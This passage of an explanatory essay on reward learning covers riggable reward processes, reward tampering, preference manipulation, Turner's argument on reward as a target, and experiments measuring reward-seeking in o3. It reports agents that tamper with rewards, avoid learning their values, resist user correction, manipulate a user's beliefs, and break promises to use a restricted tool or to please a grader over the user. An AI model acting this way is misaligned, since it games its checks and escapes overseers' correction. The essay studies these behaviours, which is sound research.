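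| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | $\frac12 R_B + \frac12 R_D$ | $\frac12 R_B + \frac12 R_D$ | unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | riggable |

If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't make banking more likely. But if the parents disagree, the career depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the environment determines the reward.

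Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whatever an agent plans to do, its future beliefs about its environment, averaged over everything it might observe, equal its present beliefs. The sum above therefore reduces to $\sum_\mu P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)\, e_\eta(\mu)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. Here $e_\eta(\mu)$ is the average reward function in environment $\mu$.

The converse holds only in expectation. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one, usually over a larger set of environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history and therefore the same best policies. The reward functions in the constructed process can look odd. For the child with independent parents, the reward is $\frac32 R_B - \frac12 R_D$ if both would say "banker", $\frac32 R_D - \frac12 R_B$ if both would say "doctor", and $\frac12 R_B + \frac12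 R_D$ if they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", the father is still equally likely to give either answer, so the average is exactly $R_B$.

An unriggable process can still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The program will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The construction gives an uninfluenceable process with the same best policy, so being uninfluenceable doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour either. Sensible behaviour also depends on which facts determine the reward.

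### Acting against every possible reward

To see how a riggable process can lead to something stranger, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function.

| Choice | Score under $R_B$ | Score under $R_D$ | Reward function the child ends up with | Value by the child's own reckoning |
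|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | $R_B$ | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | $R_D$ | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because it would then score 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, where another policy is certain to do better under every reward function. They also prove that for every riggable process, the rewards can be reassigned so that the best policy does make one.

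An agent can also avoid learning about its reward function. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents in a small grid containing money (worth 10 to a banker), a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor) and two parents the agent could ask which career to pursue. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. Until an agent asked a parent, it gave both careers equal probability. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to avoid them and take the money, for an expected reward of $\frac12 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. Under the doctor's reward function, it received −0.1, whereas going straight to the stethoscope would have given it 0.9.

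In standard decision theory, free information about the world never lowers an agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni (2025) prove a similar result for values in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. Under broad conditions, an agent gains in expectation by refining its values before it acts. An agent with a riggable learning process has no such guarantee, and the agent in the grid expected to lose by asking.

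Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the agent's task by a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the function itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if its task is instead to maximise what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on. In the grid, an agent that pursued what the mother would have said went straight to the stethoscope.

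This protection makes the agent harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs will be riggable. Designers of an uninfluenceable process have to decide many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that can interfere with the process that produces their reward. An agent may tamper with the reward function by changing the function's code or the feedback that trains it. It may also tamper with the function's input, for example by taping a picture of a diamond over a camera.

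In one example, the user wants an agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the program initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the error. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between +1 and −1. A standard agent uses the tiles to set both rewards to +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

A remedy that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber is to judge future plans by the current reward function. Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function installed then. At time $k$, a standard agent maximises the first of these sums, and a current-reward agent the second:

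$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Changing tomorrow's reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds adds nothing to the second sum. But if the reward function changes, the agent may undo its earlier work, so it matters whether the agent accounts for such changes when it plans. The table also includes two designs whose learning is uninfluenceable.

| Design | What it does in the example | Main weakness |
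|---|---|---|
| Current reward, planning for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Resists correction |
| Current reward, ignoring later changes | Passes the user, gets corrected and collects diamonds | Doesn't prepare for corrections or guard against accidental changes |
| Direct learning of the intended reward | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds | Needs a correct model of how the user's feedback relates to the user's intentions |
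| Counterfactual reward | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | May ignore a real correction that would not have happened in the counterfactual case |

All four designs assume that the reward function, or the feedback about it, is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people can read the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The designs also assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not directly on the reward function or feedback. All except the one that ignores later changes also assume that the reward function or feedback carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise, an agent might alter its reward function just to learn from the user's reaction.

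Direct learning depends heavily on its model of feedback. The designer has to supply this model because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't check the model against data. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual design avoids this problem but requires the agent to predict how the user would have behaved in a situation that never occurred. Either kind of agent may also seek information by unwelcome means, such as interrogating the user.

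Everitt and colleagues suggest combining approaches so that the agent learns the intended reward but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch it off, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

MuZero scores imagined futures with its own reward predictor, which training fits to the rewards the agent actually receives. If tampering raised those rewards, MuZero would learn to predict the increase and plan for it. It is therefore not a current-reward agent, though its use of its own predictor may make it look like one.

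### Tampering with the input

A reward function that sees the whole history of actions and observations can in principle prevent input tampering. For example, it could give reward only while the agent follows a policy known to do the task. A developer who already knew such a policy would rarely need the agent, so Everitt and colleagues also consider Hibbard's proposal of basing the reward on the agent's beliefs. Fake pictures of diamonds then wouldn't increase the reward if the agent knew they were fake.

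The reward function then has to interpret the agent's internal representation of its beliefs, which further training can change. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as $(0.9, 0.1)$, while another represents the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward equal to the first number would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 if the agent switched models, even though its beliefs had not changed. Similarly, the preferences of Puri and Prakash's reward models reversed when the representations changed, although the scalar head barely changed.

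### When people's preferences change

The current reward function can also be a poor guide if the agent can influence the preferences it describes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first step towards this at −100, but once converted he rates each further step at +100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

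Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him believing in them, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because Bob will keep asking for more conspiracies.

Even a fixed initial reward can give a system reason to change someone. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though each step is worth −10 by his new standards. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

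### Frozen reward models

In the usual form of RLHF, as Lu and colleagues describe it, the reward model stays frozen while the policy learns. The same reward function applies whatever the policy writes, so this stage is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, provided that the policy can't access the files or computers involved. A policy can still exploit the reward model's errors, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimization.

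Freezing the reward model also doesn't prevent a policy from influencing the preference data, which often consist of responses written by an earlier version of that policy. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing "can you" with either good responses that used the word "AI" or poor ones that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.

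In pairs of answers with otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, while the reward model preferred the one with it 76.9% of the time. After reinforcement learning on this reward, the share of the policy's answers containing the word rose from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

The policy's influence on the reward model was only part of the cause. When Hahm and colleagues used four outside reward models that preferred answers without "AI" to pick the highest-scoring of several answers, the word still became more common, because this policy's better answers contained it. To isolate the reward model's contribution, they trained two ordinary language models on rewards learned from the first policy's data. The share of answers with "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link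 between quality and the word into the policy, and whether such links arise in normal training is an open question.

### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

Some developers retrain the reward model as the policy improves, using labels on the policy's latest responses. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization shrank over successive rounds, but the improvement levelled off after three.

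Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable if the policy can shift what the reward model is expected to learn. The policy may still have no incentive to do so, because each round normally rewards a response according to the current reward model and gives it no credit for its effect on the next one. In this respect, ordinary retraining resembles the current-reward design that ignores later changes. A policy that planned across rounds would be more worrying, because it could choose its responses partly for their effect on later rewards.

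Retraining eventually reduced the bias in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. In the second and third rounds, the word "AI" spread as fast as in the first. By the fifth it spread much more slowly, because nearly all the newly added answers contained the word, so comparisons between them gave no information about it. But the quality of the answers also improved more slowly.

### Sharing weights with the policy

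If the policy and the reward model share weights, every update to the policy can also change the reward. Suppose a model writes good and bad answers equally often, and scores the good ones 1.0 and the bad ones 0.2. Its average reward is 0.6. Writing good answers 75% of the time would raise the average to 0.8. Scoring the bad answers 0.6 would also raise it to 0.8, even if the model wrote no better than before.

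*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that ordinary training does not favor real improvement over this kind of inflation. With a separate, frozen verifier, only a change in the answers can raise the expected reward. In an experiment with shared weights and no safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps and ended well below its starting score.

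As in URPO, shared weights can also help while the model's judgements are reliable. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) shows mathematically how this can reverse when errors in the rewards distort an update badly enough. The update then makes the model a worse judge, which makes the next round of rewards even less reliable.

Developers can limit the problem by keeping part of the reward outside the shared weights. URPO does this with rankings from people or another AI. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), one Qwen3-8B model writes both the answers and the rubrics for judging them, while a smaller frozen model scores the answers. Training can therefore change the rubrics' criteria, but not how the frozen model scores a given answer against a given rubric.

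## How the learned reward relates to what the trained system pursues

Keeping a reward model separate from the policy protects the reward, but it doesn't ensure that the policy will aim for what the reward measures. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, even though nothing was wrong with the reward. Experiments on over-optimization and on values inherited from a base model mostly show what a reward model scores highly, rather than what a policy trained on those scores comes to aim for.

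### Reward in training and reward in deciding

When the reward model scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, RLHF changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by roughly

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes this response more likely, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the advantage $A$ measures how much better the response scored than expected. The reward affects only $A$, so it determines how far the parameters move and whether the update makes the response more or less likely. The policy never receives the reward as an input. After training, a chatbot can answer users without running a reward model.

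Reversing the sign of the learned reward after training shows how much a system still depends on it:

| Arrangement | Where the learned reward enters a decision | Effect of reversing it after training |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF policy on its own | Nowhere | None |
| RLHF policy with best-of-$n$ sampling | The reward model picks one of $n$ responses | The system immediately starts giving the lowest-scoring response |
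| MuZero with search, in Atari games | The search adds up predicted rewards | Choices change where the search reaches the reward, but the old value estimates remain |
| MuZero acting from its policy alone | Nowhere | None |

Calling the learned reward "the agent's goal" is therefore fairly accurate for MuZero with search. The search formula sets the aim of collecting as much predicted reward as possible, and the reward predictor estimates where that reward is. For a chatbot, the reward model helps explain how the policy came to behave as it does, but it does not by itself determine what the policy now aims for, since two policies trained on the same reward model could aim for different things.

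DPO's implicit reward doesn't identify what the policy pursues either. It is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so it is present whenever the policy is in use, but it only shows which responses training made more or less likely. The agent that ran right would have a high implicit reward for running right whether it was heading for the coin or for the wall.

### Traits that spread without earning reward

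Training can make a trait more common even if the reward function ignores it. Evolutionary biologists describe this with the Price equation, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. Let $z(y)$ be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that a round of training multiplies the probability of each response by $w(y)$. These factors must average 1, because probabilities still have to add up to 1. The trait's new average is the mean of $wz$ under the old probabilities, so the change is

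$$\Delta \bar z = \mathbb{E}[wz] - \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[z] = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

Suppose that half of a policy's answers are correct, and that 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones begin by restating the question. Overall, 50% of answers restate it. A round of training that rewards only correctness multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.5 and of each wrong one by 0.5, so three-quarters of the answers are now correct. The share of answers that restate the question rises to $0.75 \times 60\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 55\%$, although the training did not reward restating.

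The experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* used GRPO to train a very simple policy that stores its probabilities in a table. A hidden quality of each action determined the reward, and a trait was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward. The reward function was the same in every run. Only the strength of the correlation and the trait's initial frequency varied, and both affected how the trait developed. A trait that no action had at the start could not spread.

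An aim can spread in the same way as a habit of restating questions. If several aims lead to the same rewarded behaviour in training, they all earn the same reward, so which one spreads depends on which were already common and which were easiest to learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as one influence on how the agents behaved in those environments.

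### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that capable agents trained by reinforcement learning will probably not aim primarily at reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. MuZero would fit this definition if its predictions were accurate, but Turner doubts that most trained policies would.

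His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the computations that led to it were about rubbish, such as recognising it and picking it up, so the reward strengthens those. The robot may later learn that the button strengthens whatever it has just done. Knowing this gives it no reason to press the button, because no reward has ever strengthened a plan to get reward. A robot that cares about tidying even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about the button, and less rubbish would reach the bin.

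Turner disputes the common assumption that training for high reward produces agents that want reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in the training environments, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet humans mostly pursue other things.

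Some learning algorithms have also been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner considers these proofs irrelevant to realistic agents because they assume that the agent tries everything, or at least learns the value of everything. An agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. And an agent may not pursue a reward it has never experienced, just as someone who has never taken a drug doesn't travel across the world to get it, however rewarding it would be.

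Turner also claims, more generally, that a reward is not a kind of utility function, because a utility function ranks outcomes while a reward changes the agent that receives it. The equation for $\Delta\theta$ supports him on the mechanism, since the reward appears there only as a multiplier. He recommends that designers ask which computations a reward will strengthen instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise.

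In 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment. These include PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. Turner also says he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. This is a large gap for chatbots, because a language model has been trained on text about reward functions, graders and benchmarks before it receives its first reward, whereas the robot's early computations are about rubbish.

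### The replies

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 work on learning from comparisons of video clips, disagreed in the discussion under Turner's essay. He argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should favour a policy that pursues reward. Training would leave the policy aiming at the task only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which Christiano calls an extremely strong condition.

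Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered that the order of events matters. After its first few rewards, an agent might come to like completing the task, getting the reward, or both, and he thinks it is hard to predict which. An agent that mostly liked completing the task, and was already intelligent and aware of its situation, could avoid experiences that would change that preference.

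Lukas Finnveden finds Byrnes's story plausible if reward and task differ only in extreme cases that an agent can avoid, such as an AI seizing control of the reward. He finds it less plausible if small differences are always present, because then an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. Reward models fit the second case because they make errors on ordinary responses, so a policy that could predict their scores would gain a little in most episodes. However, a policy may also learn habits from these errors, such as writing long answers because long answers scored well, without representing the reward model at all.

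Others object that Turner's conclusion covers too few algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of them. Planning agents such as MuZero are the clearest case. Turner's conclusion may not hold even if restricted to model-free training, because such training can produce a network that plans internally, and that network might plan towards reward. It might equally plan towards something else, so knowing the type of algorithm isn't enough to tell whether the trained system pursues reward.

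Both sides accept that a policy could aim at its reward, but they disagree about how likely training is to produce such a policy. Experimenters can investigate this by changing what a policy believes about its reward.

### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and others studied a model that had learned about the biases of reward models partly from documents. The model exploited biases that nobody had trained it to exploit. Since it had never been rewarded for exploiting them, habits strengthened by reward can't fully explain this, and the model had to use what it had read.

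*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper by Højmark and colleagues, builds on the same idea. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, which may be a learned reward model or an automatic checker. The definition covers models that value high scores for their own sake and those that pursue them for another reason, such as avoiding further training.

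Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned the models on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a false claim as established fact. The documents describe what somebody rewards or prefers but never how AI models respond, because a model could imitate those responses. The simplest experiment would state the grader's preferences in the prompt, but models sometimes recognise this as a test and choose whatever they think the testers want to see.

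Their first attempts failed. They had fine-tuned one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then given it documents saying that EU law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership supported EU law, so it adopted the style. A model that writes what its grader rewards may similarly be assuming that users want what the grader rewards.

To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues always put two authorities in conflict. They made two copies of each model. In the documents for the first copy, the grader favours one feature and another authority favours its opposite, and in the documents for the second copy the roles are reversed. If the feature appears in a share $p_1$ of the first copy's work and a share $p_2$ of the second copy's, the measure is the difference in log-odds:

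$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader over the other authority. That authority was the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, fictional EU law. The features were Python style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Each copy of the model was trained on about 20 million tokens of documents.

The method passed a test on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The researchers had fine-tuned one version to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. The researchers also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for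 the unmodified model.

### Results for o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. The results changed comparatively little when neither authority was the grader, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

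In a second experiment, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its coding task only by using that tool. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise and the odds ratio calculated from the two percentages.

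| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version broke its promise in about 87% of cases before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewarded completion changed this rate very little, while believing that it rewarded honesty prevented most of the broken promises. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer. Højmark and colleagues suspect that any text about honesty brings honesty to a model's attention, no matter who the text says rewards it. Comparing the two copies largely cancels this effect.

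Some models also discuss their graders in their written reasoning. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but what looked like a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late version of o3 decided to satisfy the grader and answered 4. A model can also act on a belief without mentioning it, so written reasoning is incomplete evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5 in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is more direct evidence that a policy can represent the source of its reward and use that representation.

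These results don't show that every policy trained by reinforcement learning is a reward-seeker. The versions of o3 had not had the safety training that a released model gets, and the tests were mostly about coding, where it is often obvious what a grader checks. The grader in the documents was automatic, so the results also don't show that chatbots aim at the verdicts of preference-based reward models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by a researcher writing as vigji, tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect.

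### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Turner's essay mentions one condition that would weaken its conclusion. If an agent learns many different tasks, from solving mazes to writing sonnets, every task could strengthen its thoughts about reward, while each would strengthen task-specific skills only narrowly.

*Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model of when training favors reward-seeking. On each attempt at a task, the policy either reasons about the reward or approaches the task directly, and both approaches improve with practice. On a single task, reward-seeking can become dominant if it works better from the start and the direct approach doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it improves much faster. Training on one task can also change how often the policy reasons about reward on others.

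Some invented numbers show why variety matters even when the total amount of training is fixed. Suppose that a policy reasons about its grader in one attempt out of 1,000. Such attempts succeed 80% of the time and direct ones 40%, and each update on a task closes a tenth of the remaining gap on that task. Each update also raises the log-odds of reasoning about the grader, on all tasks, by the size of the current gap. One task can then add at most $0.4 + 0.36 + 0.324 + \dots = 4$ to the log-odds before the direct approach catches up. A second task starts with a new gap, and adds almost 4 more. With 200 updates in total, the results are:

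| Number of tasks | Updates per task | Attempts that involve reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5% |
| 2 | 100 | 75% |
| 4 | 50 | over 99.9% |

The result depends mainly on the assumptions that the tendency to reason about graders carries over between tasks and that direct skills carry over less well. If that tendency didn't carry over, it would stay at about 5% on each task. If direct skills carried over just as well, the gap would close on every task at once, and the figure would again be about 5%. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic, for example, is useful in many tasks and involves no thought of reward. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a policy that reasons about reward, which the post calls unrealistic.

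Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework breaks down changes in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause them. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines.

The o3 results fit the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, but they don't test it, because the later versions simply had more training. A proper test would compare models given equal amounts of training on few and many kinds of task. Differences in the variety or amount of training, or in the models' abilities, might also explain why Olmo 3 showed no effect. Aims other than reward could also work across all kinds of task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related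 motivations are about as plausible as reward-seeking and that they carry different risks.

### Two routes from knowledge to behaviour

In the experiments on agency and communion, the reward model inherited the base model's leanings through its initial weights, which doesn't require any network to represent a grader. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, documents instead affected behaviour through their claims about what somebody rewards, and the model received no reward for acting on those claims. The late version of o3 behaved differently because it had come to expect different things of its grader.

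The two routes need different remedies. More preference pairs about the right subject might remove a leaning that a reward model has inherited, but they would not stop a policy from acting on its beliefs about the grader. Even a perfect reward model might only teach such a policy that good behaviour currently scores well.

The documents may have changed only the two copies' beliefs about how to satisfy the grader, which remained the aim of both copies of the late o3. Or they may have made one copy care more about completing tasks and the other care more about honesty. The percentages fit either explanation, much as the rat's behaviour in the maze fits either a new goal or a new belief about the water. The two explanations imply different behaviour on a task that the model is sure nobody will grade. A copy that cared about honesty would still have a reason to keep a promise there, but a copy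 that kept its promises only to satisfy the grader would not.

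## Whether learned rewards undercut the independence of goals and knowledge

If a model keeps its promises only because it believes its grader rewards honesty, its behaviour depends on what it knows as well as on what it aims for. Learned rewards mix the two more thoroughly, and someone might conclude that the usual case for AI risk rests on an outdated picture of how AI works. The argument has four steps:

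1. Classical arguments for AI risk treat an AI's goal as a free parameter, which could take almost any value however much the AI knows.
2. In systems with learned rewards, a network computes the reward from representations that also carry knowledge.
3. The goals of these systems are therefore not independent of their knowledge.
4. The classical arguments therefore lose support.

Step 2 holds for reward models built on language models, for DPO and for MuZero, but not for a program that checks answers to mathematics problems. Step 3 needs more support, because a policy may not aim at the reward that trained it, as Turner argues. Still, a policy that came to aim at something else would usually have that aim in the same parameters as its knowledge. Whether this makes the two dependent varies with the meaning of "independent":

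| Meaning | Do learned rewards keep it? | Does the orthogonality thesis require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate source | Partly. People supply labels, but the base model determines much of how they generalise. | No |
| Separate storage | Rarely. A trained head on a frozen base model keeps it, but most designs don't. | No |
| Separate variation | Mostly. Flipped labels can reverse a reward and leave most knowledge intact. | Yes, in a weak form |

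Step 1 is also ambiguous, because calling a parameter "free" may mean that it could take any value or that no value is much more likely than another.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and could be as odd as counting the grains of sand on an island.

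Bostrom accepts that intelligence and goals are not fully independent. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Reward models have a similar limit, since no reward head can score real citations above invented ones if the base model represents them identically. A base model that learns to distinguish more things therefore makes more goals possible.

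The thesis also doesn't require an AI to store its goal separately from its knowledge. Bostrom draws some support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but he adds that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. For example, an AI might be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire, and people might still be able to build it to pursue any given goal. Finding that MuZero has no separate place for its goal is therefore not evidence against the thesis.

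A goal that no sufficiently knowledgeable system could have would be evidence against the independence of goals and knowledge. The experiments on learned rewards haven't found one. For instance, Malik and colleagues' reward model, trained on flipped labels, recognised good answers and gave them low scores.

However, the thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligent system a particular goal. *General purpose intelligence* (2013) defends the stronger claim that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Even this claim doesn't cover which goals ordinary training tends to produce. Knowledge could make some goals much more likely than others while ruling out almost none, just as height and weight are correlated in people but tall, light people exist.

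Learned rewards do cast doubt on another remark in Bostrom's paper, that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. The remark is plausible if somebody has to write the goal as a formula. But Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 labels and some example comparisons to train a policy to write cheerful text, without having to define cheerfulness in code. GPT-2 had presumably already learned much of what cheerfulness involves. Cheerful writing is a much narrower goal than a full set of human values, but the result suggests that a goal can be easy to teach even if it is complicated to define.

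### A goal reversed by mistake

The sign error in Ziegler and colleagues' code is a real case of a goal changing while knowledge stayed the same. Since the policy went on writing fluent English, the first flip seems to have reversed the whole training objective, including the KL penalty, and the second to have restored the penalty. With $r$ for the learned reward, $\pi$ for the policy and $\rho$ for the original language model, this leaves

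$$-r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The best policy for this objective is proportional to $\rho\,e^{-r/\beta}$ rather than the intended $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$. The factor $\rho$, which contains GPT-2's knowledge of language, is the same in both.

The penalty left plenty of room for the policy to write nothing but sexually explicit text, which labellers had been told to mark down even if it was cheerful. In their sentiment experiments, the researchers adjusted $\beta$ to hold the KL divergence at about 10. If a policy writes only one kind of text, but otherwise writes it just as the original model would, its divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is that kind's share of the original model's output. A divergence of 10 is therefore enough to turn something the model wrote once in 22,000 attempts into the only thing it writes. (The researchers don't report the setting for the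 faulty run.)

Nobody intervened, because the researchers were asleep while the model trained. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests a safeguard like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop a production line.

The error produced only one new goal, the exact opposite of the old one, so it doesn't show that training can reach every goal equally easily. Rewarding sentences with a prime number of letters, for example, would have required new labels and a model that could count letters. The policy also wrote only 24 tokens at a time, so we can learn little from this case about long-term aims.

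### Which goals training is likely to produce

The possibility of harmful goals would matter less if training almost never produced them. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise one argument that training will often produce them. It concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. The argument is that far more goals would give an AI a reason to scheme than would make it behave well without scheming, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

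Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning gives a false prediction about arithmetic. They describe a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function chosen at random from all those that fit the examples would get only about one new problem in 20,000 right, yet the trained network generalised to new problems. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their examples and fail on everything else, but ordinary training rarely produces one. Counting the possible results of training is therefore a poor way to predict which result is likely.

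A defender of the argument might say that goals differ from functions, because a goal is a basic part of an AI that explains the rest of its behaviour. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism. If training filled a goal slot before anything else, counting the possible contents of the slot might make sense. Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism, on which an AI learns many context-dependent habits and a goal only summarises the resulting behaviour.

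They also argue that a goal slot would be inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that a system ready for any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one and can't take shortcuts that suit only that goal. This argument fits MuZero well, because MuZero learns only what helps to predict reward, value and policy. It fits language models less well, because pretraining teaches them about tax law, knitting and much else before anyone gives them a task. Much of the extra learning that a goal slot would require has therefore already been done.

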